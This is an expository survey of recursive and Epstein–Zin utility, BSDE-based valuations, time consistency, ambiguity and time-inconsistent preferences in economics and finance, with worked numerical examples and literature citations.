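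Several mathematicians have defended negative θ. According to Tai (2026), in *Consumption and Investment in Incomplete Markets with Epstein–Zin Preferences in Infinite Horizon*, Shigeta showed that an order-preserving change of the utility scale removes the bubble, and constructed an infinite-horizon utility as a limit of finite-horizon ones. In a doctoral thesis, Dang accepts that the usual transversality condition picks the wrong utility for empirically relevant parameters, but proposes another characterization with its own existence and uniqueness conditions.

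The riskless formula shows why the scale matters. U^{1/θ} ranks plans exactly as Y does, and in the example it equals e^{−δt}, which tends to zero as a discounted total should. Suppose the agent lives for 200 years and then consumes a final amount. The final term in the equation for U is about 26 billion times as large as U_0, but halving the final amount lowers utility only as much as a 1.1 per cent cut in consumption throughout. So without risk, the size of the final term in that equation greatly overstates its effect on the ranking. With risk, the change of scale brings back a Z² term, and the calculation is no longer this simple.

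### The optimal plan in a constant market

An investor can hold a safe asset with interest rate r and a share with average growth rate μ and volatility σ. She keeps a fraction π of her wealth X in the share and consumes a fraction l of it per year. Let V be her utility in units of steady consumption, so that consuming 1 for ever gives V = 1. Trying V = kX in the version of the equation with a variance multiplier gives

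r + π(μ−r) − ½γπ²σ² − l + (δ/ρ)[(l/k)^ρ − 1] = 0.

The left-hand side falls as k rises, so the largest k comes from maximizing it over π and l. Only the second and third terms contain π, and they give

π = (μ−r)/(γσ²).

The first three terms then add up to R = r + (μ−r)²/(2γσ²), the safe return that she would like exactly as much as access to the market. The best consumption rate is

l = ψδ + (1−ψ)R.

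So the portfolio depends on γ but not on ψ. Herdegen and colleagues derive the same policy by comparing plans with constant fractions. Their later papers prove that this policy is optimal among all affordable plans if θ is between 0 and 1, and among right-continuous plans with a unique proper utility if θ is above 1.

The table uses r = 2 per cent, μ = 8 per cent, σ = 20 per cent and δ = 2 per cent.

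| γ | ψ | θ | Wealth in the share | Wealth consumed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 2.75% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 3.50% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 5 | 25% | 2.38% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 50% | 3.13% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 8 | 50% | 2.30% |
| 3 | 1.5 | −6 | 50% | 1.25% |

With γ = 3, R is 3.5 per cent, which is above the discount rate δ, so the investor gains by postponing consumption. The more willing she is to shift consumption over time (the higher her ψ), the more she postpones. If δ were also 3.5 per cent, she would consume 3.5 per cent of her wealth a year whatever her ψ.

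Risk aversion γ affects consumption only through R, and the direction of the effect depends on ψ. Raising γ from 3 to 6 lowers R to 2.75 per cent. For ψ = 0.5, the consumption rate then falls because the investor needs to save more for later years. For ψ = 1.5, it rises from 1.25 to 1.63 per cent because saving is less attractive.

In the first row, k = l²/δ ≈ 0.038, so a million euros is worth as much to her as a sure 37,800 euros a year forever. With only the safe asset, it would be worth 20,000 euros a year.

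The formula requires the rate l to be positive. With γ = 3, l is negative once ψ exceeds 7/3. Postponing consumption then always raises utility, so no plan is optimal.

### Markets that change

Interest rates, expected returns and volatility change over time, and an investor often can't trade away all the risk in these changes. Such a market is incomplete. Kraft, Seifried and Steffensen found explicit solutions for some incomplete markets, but only if

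ψ = 2 − γ + (1−γ)²q²/γ,

where q is the correlation between the share's noise and the noise in the state of the market. This ties together the two constants that Epstein–Zin utility was meant to separate. With γ = 3, it makes ψ at most 1/3.

Two papers from 2026 remove this restriction for an infinite horizon. Bayraktar and Lawless (2026), in *Infinite Horizon Optimal Consumption*, treat θ between 0 and 1 and any number of shares, with one untraded state variable. Their assumptions are:

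- The market's coefficients are smooth functions of the state, in the sense that the first derivatives of the drifts and interest rate and the second derivatives of the variances and covariances are Hölder continuous. The covariance matrix of returns is positive definite, and the state's volatility is never zero.
- The equations for returns and state determine their joint distribution uniquely, and the total squared correlation between them is constant.
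- There is no arbitrage, in the sense that adjusted probabilities exist under which discounted share prices are local martingales.
- The constant-market consumption rate l, calculated in each state as if that state would last for ever, stays above some positive number.
- Under one particular change of the state's drift, the state has a stationary distribution and keeps returning to every level. It need not do so under the true probabilities.

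Which markets the condition on l rules out depends on the investor. If γ = 1.5, ψ = 0.5 and δ is 2 per cent, l is 1 per cent plus half of R. A very high expected return on shares then does not violate the condition, but the interest rate must not fall without limit. If ψ is above 1, a higher return lowers l, so the reward for risk must be bounded.

Bayraktar and Lawless show that the value function can be obtained from the unique minimizer of an integral over the states. The integral penalizes rapid changes from one state to the next, and minimizing its other terms alone would give the constant-market rate in each state. Discretizing the integral lets one calculate the optimal policy without choosing artificial boundary conditions.

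Tai also covers θ above 1, under similar smoothness assumptions and with a state that can take any real value or any positive value. Tai solves the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation on bounded intervals and lets them grow. For θ between 0 and 1, the resulting plan is optimal among all admissible plans. For θ above 1 and γ below 1, it is optimal among right-continuous plans with exactly one proper utility. If γ is also above 1, Tai proves optimality only within a smaller class of plans that satisfy an additional comparison condition. The investor in the first row of the table falls into this last case.

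### Utility built forward in time

Everything so far fixes the aggregator, the horizon and the model of the market at the start. Bensaid, Matoussi and Zariphopoulou (2026), in *Forward recursive aggregator systems and the forward Epstein–Zin recursive paradigm*, let all three change as information arrives. They look for a random utility of wealth U(t, x) and an aggregator F such that

U(t, X_t) + ∫_0^t F(s, c_s, U, Z_s) ds

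is a local supermartingale, which tends to fall, under every admissible plan, and a local martingale under an optimal one. (U here is a function of wealth, not the transformed utility above.) Prices are continuous and follow Brownian motions, and wealth is in units of the safe asset.

In a BSDE, the final condition determines how utility responds to noise, whereas in the forward approach the modeller chooses the volatility of U(t, x). The resulting equation runs forward, is ill-posed and has no general existence theory. Bensaid and colleagues therefore add explicit bounds on the inputs to obtain admissible optimal plans.

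In the forward Epstein–Zin case, U(t, x) = Φ_t x^{1−γ}/(1−γ), and the aggregator is a process Ψ_t times a fixed function of consumption and utility. This case has explicit solutions for constant coefficients and for the Heston model, in which volatility is random.

The constant market above shows what the starting value does. Let Ψ be constant and equal to δ, and let Φ be free of noise. The optimal share is still (μ−r)/(γσ²), the consumption rate is δ^ψ/Ξ_t with Ξ = Φ^{ψ/θ}, and

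Ξ′ = lΞ − δ^ψ,

where l is the constant-market rate. For γ = 3 and ψ = 0.5, starting at Ξ = 5.14 keeps consumption at 2.75 per cent of wealth for ever. Starting at 1, the investor consumes at an initial rate of 14 per cent and has spent everything after 7.9 years. Starting at 10, she begins at 1.4 per cent and consumes an ever smaller fraction.

### A test in discrete time

For discrete periods there is a sharp criterion. Borovička and Stachurski (2019), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Existence and Uniqueness of Recursive Utilities*, define M_C as the long-run growth factor of consumption per period, adjusted for risk with the certainty equivalent for γ. Their test value is

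Λ = β M_C^{1−1/ψ}.

When consumption growth depends on a Markov state with values in a closed, bounded set, the ratio of utility to consumption has exactly one finite solution if Λ is below 1, and successive approximation converges to it. If Λ is 1 or more, there is no finite solution.

For Bansal and Yaron's consumption process with γ = 7.5, M_C is 1.00045 a month. With β = 0.998 and ψ = 1.5, Λ is 0.998, so a solution exists if the state stays in a bounded range, even though θ is −19.5. The sign of θ does not affect the test because Borovička and Stachurski measure utility in units of consumption, as in the change of scale that removes the bubble in the case without risk. They also look only for finite positive ratios of utility to consumption that depend on the current state, which excludes solutions in which consumption after some date has no effect.

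For the optimal plan in the constant market, Λ = e^{−l} per year, so the test reduces to l > 0.

Bounding the state can change whether a solution exists and whether it is unique. Christensen (2021), in *Existence and uniqueness of recursive utilities without boundedness*, gives two examples that cover Epstein–Zin utility with ψ = 1. In one, the logarithm of consumption volatility is normally distributed. The certainty equivalent then involves the mean of the exponential of an exponential of a normal variable, which is infinite, so the equation has no solution. In the other, economic disasters arrive at a randomly changing rate, and published parameter values give two solutions. Both models have exactly one solution if the state is cut off at any level, however high. Numerical methods always cut it off, so they can find a solution to a model that has none. Christensen proves existence and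 uniqueness for ψ = 1 when the distribution of consumption growth has sufficiently thin tails.

### What it takes to have these preferences

*Equilibrium prices under hidden Markov fundamentals* (2026) observes that no simple general conditions guarantee that Epstein–Zin utility exists and is unique over an infinite horizon. A complete description of an agent's Epstein–Zin preferences must therefore include a class of plans and, where several solutions exist, a rule for choosing one, as well as δ, γ and ψ.

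The preferences do not rank a plan that has no utility. One can assign such a plan minus infinity, but this is a substantive claim about the agent. With γ = 3, it would make her indifferent between a final amount drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and one drawn uniformly from 0 to 100, because both would get minus infinity.

If a plan has several utilities, agents with the same three constants can behave differently. Suppose the investor in the first row of the table uses the solutions that ignore consumption after 50 years. Her utility satisfies the same equation at every date, and she still holds half her wealth in the share. But she consumes 3.7 per cent of her wealth in the first year instead of 2.75, and has nothing left after 50 years. An observer could tell her from an agent with the proper utility by her saving, but not by her portfolio.

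## Which ways of valuing the future are time-consistent

Time consistency means that if two consumption plans c and c′ coincide until a date s and V_s(c′) ≥ V_s(c) in every case, then V_0(c′) ≥ V_0(c), with a strict inequality if V_s(c′) > V_s(c) with positive probability. Every utility that solves a scalar BSDE with a Lipschitz generator is time-consistent, which follows from two results from El Karoui and colleagues. By the flow property, V(c) and V(c′) solve BSDEs on [0, s] with terminal conditions V_s(c) and V_s(c′). These BSDEs have the same generator because the plans coincide until s, so the comparison theorem gives V_0(c′) ≥ V_0(c), and its strict part gives the strict inequality.

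The proof needs both the flow property and the comparison theorem. Under hyperbolic discounting, the generator depends on the date from which the agent judges the future, so the flow property fails. Systems of BSDEs have the flow property but in general no comparison theorem. Suppose Ann's generator is minus Ben's value, and Ben's generator is 0. One plan gives Ann 1 and Ben 3 at date 1, and the other gives both nothing. At date 1 Ann prefers the first plan, but at date 0 she values it at 1 − 3 = −2 and prefers the second.

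Strictness also matters. The agent with generator −2√Y values a sure later payment at 0 today, so it would give the payment away and regret doing so an instant later.

An agent's attitudes can change over time and still be time-consistent. Peng (2005), in *Dynamically Consistent Nonlinear Evaluations and Expectations*, shows that a consistent valuation for one period and a different one for the next always combine into a consistent valuation for both. Suppose an agent has generator −0.1|Z| in the first year and −0.3|Z| in the second. She values W_2 at W_1 − 0.3 after one year and at −0.4 at the start. She never reverses a choice, because at the start she already applies the second-year generator to the second year.

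### Valuations that behave like expectations

In 1997 Peng defined the g-expectation of a payment ξ as the starting value Y_0 of the BSDE with terminal condition ξ and generator g. The generator must be Lipschitz, and it must equal 0 whenever Z = 0 so that a sure amount keeps its value. The conditional g-expectation at time t is Y_t. As with an ordinary expectation, a larger payment has a larger value, and valuing a payment at time t and then valuing the result at time 0 gives the same answer as valuing the payment directly at time 0. But a g-expectation need not be additive, so the value of two payments together can differ from the sum of their values.

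If an agent knows at t that an event has occurred, the payments she would have received otherwise do not affect Y_t. The values at the start also determine all later ones, because Y_t is the only quantity known at t that can replace ξ in every event known at t without changing the value at the start.

The probabilities of events determine an ordinary expectation, but not a nonlinear one. Coquet, Hu and colleagues (2002), in *Filtration-consistent nonlinear expectations and related g-expectations*, point to utility functions that equal x for x between 0 and 1 and differ from x elsewhere. Suppose utility rises half as fast above 1. An agent who values bets by their certainty equivalents under this function values any bet that pays 1 or nothing at its probability of winning, as a risk-neutral agent would. But she values an equal chance of 0 or 3 at 1, while a risk-neutral agent values it at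 1.5.

Coquet and colleagues also ask whether every well-behaved consistent valuation comes from a BSDE. They prove that it does under these conditions:

- All information comes from Brownian motion, and payments have finite variance.
- A larger payment has a strictly larger value, and a sure amount is worth itself.
- At every date t, each payment has a value known at t that can replace it in any event known at t without changing the value at the start.
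- Adding an amount already known at t raises the value at t by exactly that amount.
- For some constant μ, adding a payment η raises the value at the start by at most the g-expectation of η with generator μ|Z|.

The valuation is then the g-expectation for exactly one generator f(t, Z), which is Lipschitz with constant μ. The last condition limits optimism and pessimism. Adding a payment can raise the valuation by at most the payment's expected amount under the most optimistic model in which the noise has a drift between −μ and μ.

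In the proof, the last two conditions bound the value process between the solutions of two BSDEs with generators −μ|Z| and μ|Z|. The Doob–Meyer theorem writes a process that tends to fall as a fair game minus an accumulated loss. A nonlinear version of it then shows that the value has no jumps and that its average rate of change is at most μ|Z| in absolute value. The rest of the proof finds the function f that gives this rate.

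An observer can estimate f by experiment, as Peng suggests. The agent's value for z times the change in W over a short period h is about f(t, z)h. If she values the change in W over 0.01 years at −0.003, then f(t, 1) is about −0.3.

The conditions exclude some reasonable valuations, such as the entropic certainty equivalent, which violates the last condition because its generator has unbounded slope. Coquet and colleagues give another example, the certainty equivalent for the utility function x^{5/3}. Peng's 2005 theorem drops the requirements that sure amounts keep their value and that known amounts can be taken out, so it also covers discounting. *Representation for filtration-consistent nonlinear expectations under a general domination condition* (2015) replaces the bound μ|Z| with a more general one. Coquet and colleagues doubt that the theorem extends to all kinds of information, because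 comparison can fail when news arrives in jumps.

### When only the probabilities matter

Many common rules for valuing a payment use only its probability distribution. Combined with time consistency, this leaves very little choice. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, consider a sequence of dates with a new, independent random number at each. They assume that a sure amount is worth itself, that a larger payment has a strictly larger value, and that the value is continuous and satisfies a weak condition on small gambles. If the valuation is time-consistent and depends only on distributions, it must be the certainty equivalent of expected utility,

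c(ξ) = u^{−1}(E[u(ξ)]),

for some increasing function u, and every later value uses the same u. If known amounts can also be taken out, only the entropic family remains, along with its limits, the expected payment and the worst case. The coefficient λ may be negative, for an agent who likes risk.

The proof for the entropic family starts with a small coin toss. Suppose an agent would pay 0.005 to avoid a toss for plus or minus 0.1. An entropic agent with λ ≈ 1 would pay the same. Now repeat the toss, adding 0.005 each time as compensation. Each step of this random walk is worth nothing to either agent, so by consistency the walk is worth nothing to them under any stopping rule. A suitable stopping rule can approximate any bounded distribution, and an agent who looks only at distributions must value a gamble the same as a stopped walk with the same distribution. The amount she would pay to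 avoid one small toss therefore determines how she values every gamble. She would pay about 0.91 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing 5, although the expected loss is 0.05.

Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, prove the entropic result with only two periods.

If a BSDE with generator f(Z) gives the same value to payments with the same distribution, f must be quadratic. The payments W_1 and 2W_{1/4} are both normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The first is worth f(1) and the second f(2)/4, so f(2) = 4f(1). The same argument applies to other multiples. With f = −0.3|Z|, which is not quadratic, the first payment is worth −0.3 and the second −0.15.

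Bensaid, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026), in *Law-invariant BSDEs and dynamic risk measures*, prove that if a law-invariant valuation leaves sure amounts unchanged, its generator must be k(Y)|Z|², even when the generator is allowed to be random and change over time. The valuation is then the certainty equivalent for a utility function u with u″/u′ = 2k. If k is constant, the valuation is entropic.

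### Risk limits that reverse themselves

A dynamic risk measure gives, at each date, the capital that a bank must hold against a position, based on what the bank knows by then. Value at risk at the 5 per cent level is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds with probability at most 5 per cent. Average value at risk is the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases. Both depend only on the distribution of the loss. Average value at risk is not entropic, so by Kupper and Schachermayer's theorem it cannot be time-consistent when a bank recalculates it at every date. The theorem does not cover value at risk, because value at risk is 0 for any loss with a probability below 5 per cent, but Kupper and Schachermayer point to counterexamples showing that it is inconsistent too.

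In the following example, good or bad news arrives at date 1 with equal probability, and any loss occurs at date 2. Position A has a 6 per cent chance of losing 11 after bad news and a 6 per cent chance of losing 1 after good news. Position B is certain to lose 10 after bad news and loses nothing after good news.

| | At the start | After bad news | After good news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk, A | 1 | 11 | 1 |
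| Value at risk, B | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Average value at risk, A | 7 | 11 | 1 |
| Average value at risk, B | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Under either measure, a bank that wants to hold as little capital as possible chooses A at the start but then prefers B, whatever news arrives.

The bank can restore consistency by working backward. It first calculates the risk measure at date 1, then treats the result as a loss and applies the measure again. For average value at risk, this gives 11 for A and 10 for B at the start, which agrees with the ranking at date 1. Beiglböck and colleagues show that such nested measures form a much larger family than the entropic measures. Under mild conditions, they are exactly the consistent measures that depend only on the distribution of the loss and on how information about it arrives. The one-step measure can differ from period to period.

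A drawback of nesting is that the measured risk depends on when information arrives. Suppose a bank has a 1 per cent chance of losing 100. If it learns the result in one step, its average value at risk, the mean loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases, is 20. If the loss instead requires two independent events, one in each period and each with probability 10 per cent, the nested measure is 100. Once the first event has happened, the chance of losing 100 is 10 per cent, so the worst 5 per cent of cases all lose 100 and the measure is 100. The first event also has a 10 per cent chance, so it covers the worst 5 per cent of cases at the start, and the measure is again 100.

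Shorter periods make this worse. A coin toss that wins or loses √h has an average value at risk of √h, so over a total time T the nested measure of T/h tosses is T/√h, which grows without bound as h shrinks. The limit can be a BSDE only if the one-step measure becomes milder as the periods get shorter.

### Beliefs that can be recombined

So far the agent has known the probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities is consistent with both choices. Economists call uncertainty about the probabilities ambiguity. In Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's model, the agent has a set of possible beliefs and values each bet at its lowest expected utility over that set. This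 explains both choices, since red has value 1/3 and black 0, while "black or yellow" has value 2/3 and "red or yellow" 1/3.

Such an agent can contradict herself over time. Suppose she will see two tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.4 or 0.6, and she doesn't know which. A bet that pays 1 if the tosses match wins with probability 0.52 in either case, so it is worth 0.52 to her. Once she has seen the first toss, the probability that the second matches it is 0.4 or 0.6, so the bet is worth 0.4 to her. At the start she prefers the bet to a sure 0.45, but after the first toss, whatever its result, she prefers the 0.45.

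*Ambiguity, Risk, and Asset Returns in Continuous Time* (Chen and Epstein, 2002) avoids this by requiring the set of beliefs to be rectangular. A set is rectangular if it contains every belief you can build by choosing, at each date and in each situation, any of the set's probabilities for the next step. For the coin, the set must include the belief that heads has probability 0.4 after heads and 0.6 after tails. The bet is then worth 0.4 from the start, and the reversal disappears. With any rectangular set, choosing the worst belief once for the whole future gives the same value as choosing the worst probabilities anew at every step.

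In continuous time, each alternative belief gives W a drift. If the drift may take any value between −κ and κ at every moment, which Chen and Epstein call κ-ignorance, the utility of a consumption plan solves

−dV = [f(c, V) − κ|Z|] dt − Z dW.

With f = 0, κ = 0.3 and T = 1, W_T and −W_T are each worth −0.3, because the worst drift is −0.3 for W_T and 0.3 for −W_T. A risk-neutral agent with a single belief would give them opposite values. Together they pay 0 for certain, which is worth 0, although their separate values add up to −0.6. The ambiguity-averse agent would pay at most 0.7 for the payment 1 + W_T and would ask at least 1.3 to take on the obligation to pay it. At prices in between, she neither buys nor sells.

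For any given plan, some belief in the set gives the same utility as the whole set. Chen and Epstein point out that an economist who observes only one market equilibrium therefore can't distinguish ambiguity from mistaken beliefs. But choices in other settings can reveal the difference. Their model splits the extra return on a share into a premium for risk and one for ambiguity, so it can explain high average share returns with less risk aversion. If κ is 0 for one source of noise and 0.3 for another, the agent treats payments with the same reference distribution differently, as Ellsberg's subjects did.

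The model has two limitations. A constant κ means that the agent never learns, as if each ball came from a new urn. Chen and Epstein's general version lets the set of drifts depend on what the agent has observed, but they give no specific rule for how it should do so. The same events must also be possible under all the beliefs, so the agent can be unsure about drifts but not about volatilities.

Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who adapted robust control to economics, limit alternative models by their relative entropy. If the agent adds a penalty as the entropy accumulates, she gets the entropic generator −(λ/2)|Z|² and her choices are consistent. But a fixed cap on total entropy is not rectangular. With a cap of 0.045 and T = 1, the worst model gives W a drift of −0.3, so W_1 is worth −0.3. If she applies the same cap afresh at date 1/2, the worst drift for the remaining half-year is −0.424.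 The remaining change in W is then worth −0.212, so she will pay 0.2 to remove that risk, whatever the value of W_{1/2}. At the start she values that plan at −0.412 and would rather keep W_1.

She could avoid the reversal by carrying forward only the unused part of the cap, but then she has to remember how the worst model divided it among events that did not happen. Chen and Epstein criticise the preferences behind robust control for violating the usual definition of consistency and for letting unrealised events affect later preferences.

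### What an agent must give up

In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between 3,000 for sure and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. Four out of five took the sure amount. But 65 per cent preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000, although both chances are a quarter of those in the first choice. Expected utility theory rules out this reversal. Suppose the second choice has two stages. The game has a 75 per cent chance of ending with nothing, and otherwise the player gets the first choice. Someone with these preferences has to give up one of three principles.

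Someone who gives up consistency plans to go for the 4,000 but takes the sure 3,000 on reaching the second stage. They might pay to switch plans at the start and pay again to switch back.

An agent who stops ignoring unrealised alternatives goes for the 4,000 at the second stage because of the earlier 75 per cent risk. Machina (1989) defends this in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. In his view, a risk that the agent has borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", not in the sense of being irrelevant. In one of his examples, a mother with a single treat and two children prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child directly. Once the toss has picked out one child, she doesn't want to toss again, because both children have had their chance. It is hard to decide how far back to go. If past risks matter, an agent's choice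 today may depend on every risk she has ever taken, and an observer who does not know her history can predict very little.

The third principle is indifference to when lotteries resolve, which makes the two-stage game equivalent to a single draw with the same probabilities. An agent who gives up this principle may choose the 3,000 in the two-stage game, both in advance and on reaching the second stage, and still prefer the 20 per cent chance of 4,000 in a single draw. Of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects, 78 per cent chose the 3,000 in the two-stage version, although they had to decide before the first stage. This supports giving up the third principle as a description of behaviour, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is reasonable.

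Peter Hammond proved in the 1980s that consistency and the neglect of unrealised alternatives lead to expected utility if the agent also treats a compound lottery like the equivalent single one. Recursive utility keeps the first two principles and gives up the third. For Epstein–Zin utility, a condition from Bensaid, Dumitrescu and colleagues shows exactly when this happens. Suppose the generator is h(t, y) + F(t, y)|z|², where h describes how value changes without risk. They prove that the value of a final payment depends only on its distribution if and only if

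∂F/∂t − h ∂F/∂y − F ∂h/∂y = ½ ∂²h/∂y².

With steady consumption c, Epstein–Zin utility has h = (δ/ρ)(c^ρ y^{1−ρ} − y) and F = −γ/(2y). The left-hand side is then −½γδc^ρ y^{−1−ρ} and the right-hand side is −½(1−ρ)δc^ρ y^{−1−ρ}. They are equal only if γ = 1 − ρ = 1/ψ, the case of discounted expected utility. For all other values of γ, the agent cares about when she learns what the final payment will be.

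Chen and Epstein's agent also gives up the third principle, and the order of information can have a large effect on her. Suppose someone draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn and first says only whether it is yellow. To be rectangular, the set of beliefs must combine any probability of yellow between 0 and 2/3 with any probability of red between 1/3 and 1 if the ball is not yellow. The set then includes the belief that the ball is certainly red, so the value of a bet on "black or yellow" falls from 2/3 to 0, even though the urn is known to contain 60 such balls. The agent now prefers "red or yellow", which is still worth 1/3, so the model no longer explains one of the two choices it was meant to explain.

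An ambiguity-averse agent who keeps her original beliefs may want to avoid information. In the coin example, she knows she will exchange the bet for 0.45 after seeing the first toss. If she doesn't see it, she keeps a bet worth 0.52, so she would pay up to 0.07 not to look. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature: A Critical Assessment* (2009) that this aversion to information, and a similar sensitivity to sunk costs, are absurd enough to count against treating Ellsberg's choices as rational. They suggest that people follow a rule of thumb that protects them when someone else might manipulate the odds, and misapply it in the laboratory.

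Marciano Siniscalchi replied in the same year that the agent refuses to look at the first toss as a way of committing herself. If she could bind herself to keep the bet, seeing the toss would do her no harm. Since she can't, she correctly foresees that seeing it would lead her to a choice she now regards as worse. He thus defends her refusal as a sensible response to inconsistent preferences, but leaves open whether a rational agent should have those preferences.

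## Objectives that change with time, and three kinds of agent

The proof that BSDE values are time-consistent assumes that the agent uses the same generator and terminal condition whenever she evaluates her plans. Many objectives violate this assumption. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo (2026), in *Here, there and everywhere*, name three main causes: discounting that is not exponential, nonlinear functions of an expectation, and reference points that the agent resets to the current state.

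### Where the date of judgement enters

Suppose an agent receives satisfaction u_t at each date t and, judging from date s, gives it the weight w(t − s). Her value at s is Y^s_s, where Y^s solves

−dY^s_t = w(t − s) u_t dt − Z^s_t dW_t,  with Y^s_T = 0.

Each date s has its own equation, which has the flow property and obeys the comparison theorem. But the value at date 0 depends on what happens after s through Y^0_s, while the agent at date s maximizes Y^s_s. With exponential weights w(t) = k^t, Y^0_s equals k^s Y^s_s, so both give the same ranking of plans. With other weights the rankings can differ, and a plan that raises Y^s_s can then lower the value at date 0.

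A mean–variance investor maximizes E[X_T] − Var(X_T)/(2c), where X_T is her final wealth and c is her tolerance for risk. Variance is the average squared distance from the forecast, so at date s she maximizes the expectation of

X_T − (X_T − m_s)²/(2c),  with m_s = E[X_T | F_s].

Here the generator is zero, and the terminal condition depends on the date of judgement through m_s. When news changes the forecast, she measures deviations from the new forecast.

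Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo concentrate on reference points. Suppose an investor always wants her final wealth to be as close as possible to 110 per cent of her current wealth, so that her terminal condition at time s is −(X_T − 1.1X_s)². Starting with 100, she aims for 110. If she reaches 110 early, her best choice under the original objective is to move everything into cash. But by then her target is 121, so she takes risks again. They point out that discounting is a special case, because one can add time to the state and use the current time as the reference point.

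### Strotz's theorem

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) considered a person who divides a fixed stock of consumption over a finite period, without risk or interest. Judging from date s, the person maximizes

∫_0^T w(t − s) u(C_t, t) dt.

The satisfaction u may depend on the calendar date, and each additional unit of consumption adds less to it. The weight w depends only on the distance between t and s, with w(0) = 1, and consumption before s is fixed. Strotz proved that the person will still choose the original plan at every later date if and only if w(t) = k^t for some constant k.

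The best plan at date 0 makes w(t) times the marginal satisfaction from consumption the same at every date, since otherwise moving a little consumption from one date to another would improve the plan. Marginal satisfaction must therefore grow at the rate −w′(t)/w(t). When the person reconsiders at date s, the same reasoning gives the rate −w′(t − s)/w(t − s). The two rates agree for all s and t only if w′/w is constant, which makes w exponential.

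For example, suppose someone with logarithmic utility has 11 slices of cake to eat over three days, with weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The best plan divides the cake in proportion to the weights, giving 6, 3 and 2 slices. On the second day, 5 slices remain and the weights for the two days left are 1 and 1/2, so the person now prefers to eat 3.33 and 1.67 slices. If the weights were 1, 1/2 and 1/4, the weight would halve each day and the person would have no reason to change the plan on the second day.

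Strotz distinguishes how far away a date is from the date itself. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is a birthday, or care little about it because it is months away. The birthday's effect can be included in u without causing conflict, because its importance does not change as the day approaches. The theorem also allows u and the constraints to be much more complicated, as long as they do not depend on the date of judgement. But it covers only weighted sums of this kind, so other time-consistent utilities, such as Uzawa's, need not have a constant discount rate.

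### Three kinds of agent

Someone who does not notice the conflict makes a new plan at every date and follows it only until the next one. Strotz called such people spendthrifts, and later writers call them naive. Someone who notices the conflict may precommit, either by removing later options or by attaching a penalty to them. Strotz had his own salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although being paid sooner would have earned him interest. Someone who cannot precommit may look for the best plan among those she will actually carry out. Strotz called this consistent planning, and Hernández and Possamaï (2021), in *Me, myself and I*, call the person who does it sophisticated.

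Suppose an agent gives full weight to what happens now and half weight to everything later, however much later. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak used weights of this kind in 1968, and David Laibson later popularized them in economics. A task costs 3.5 if done at date 0 or 6 if done at date 1, and brings a benefit of 8 at date 2. The table gives the value of each plan, counting only what is still to come.

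| Plan | Judged at date 0 | Judged at date 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task at date 0 | −3.5 + 4 = 0.5 | 4 |
| Do the task at date 1 | −3 + 4 = 1 | −6 + 4 = −2 |
| Never do it | 0 | 0 |

The precommitted agent binds herself at date 0 to do the task at date 1, a plan worth 1 to her as judged from date 0. The naive agent makes the same plan but does not bind herself. At date 1 the cost is no longer halved, so she gives up the task and ends with 0. The sophisticated agent foresees that she would give up the task at date 1, so she does it at date 0 and gets 0.5.

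At date 0 the sophisticated agent would pay up to 0.5 for a way to commit herself. A fine of 2.5 for not doing the task at date 1 would work, and she would never have to pay it, because at date 1 she would rather do the task, which she values at −2, than pay 2.5. An agent with exponential weights 1, 1/2 and 1/4 has no use for such a fine, because she never wants to do the task. At date 0 she values it at −1.5 if done then and at −1 if done at date 1, and at date 1 she would value doing it at −2.

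Foresight does not always change behaviour. A sophisticated person knows that on the second day she will eat two thirds of whatever cake is left. Her best choice on the first day is still 6 slices, so she eats the same amount each day as the naive person. In 1968 Pollak solved the problem for both kinds of agent when satisfaction is logarithmic.

Strotz himself reached a different formula for consistent planning, concluding that the agent should replace w by the exponential function that falls at the same rate at distance zero. His calculation fixes the amount she consumes in each short interval and finds only the best way to spread it within the interval. If each self can also decide how much to leave for later selves, as with the cake, the more distant weights matter too. With logarithmic satisfaction, w(t) = 1/(1 + t) and ten years left, the sophisticated agent's consumption falls at a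 rate of 0.38 per year, whereas Strotz's formula gives a rate of 1.

### Mean and variance

A mean–variance investor with c = 10 will receive 40 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The mean is 20 and the variance is 400, so the value is 20 − 400/20 = 0. If she committed in advance to throwing away 20 after heads, the mean would be 10, the variance 100 and the value 5. She therefore prefers to make this commitment before the toss, but if the coin lands heads, she would rather keep the money.

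Karnam, Ma and Zhang (2016), in *Dynamic Approaches for Some Time Inconsistent Problems*, write this objective with two BSDEs, both with generator 0. Y¹ is the forecast of X_T and Y² the forecast of X_T², and the value is

φ(Y¹, Y²) = Y¹ + (Y¹)²/(2c) − Y²/(2c).

The pair has the flow property, but φ does not obey a comparison theorem. After heads, keeping the money gives φ = 40 and throwing half away gives φ = 20. After tails, both give 0. Yet at the start, keeping the money gives the lower value.

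The formula for splitting a variance shows what Bellman's principle leaves out:

Var(X_T) = E[Var(X_T | F_s)] + Var(E[X_T | F_s]).

At date 0, the investor counts the variance of her date-s forecast E[X_T | F_s] as risk, but by date s she knows the forecast and its variance no longer matters to her. The value at 0 is therefore lower than the expected value at s by Var(E[X_T | F_s])/(2c), and a plan that maximizes the value at s can increase this difference.

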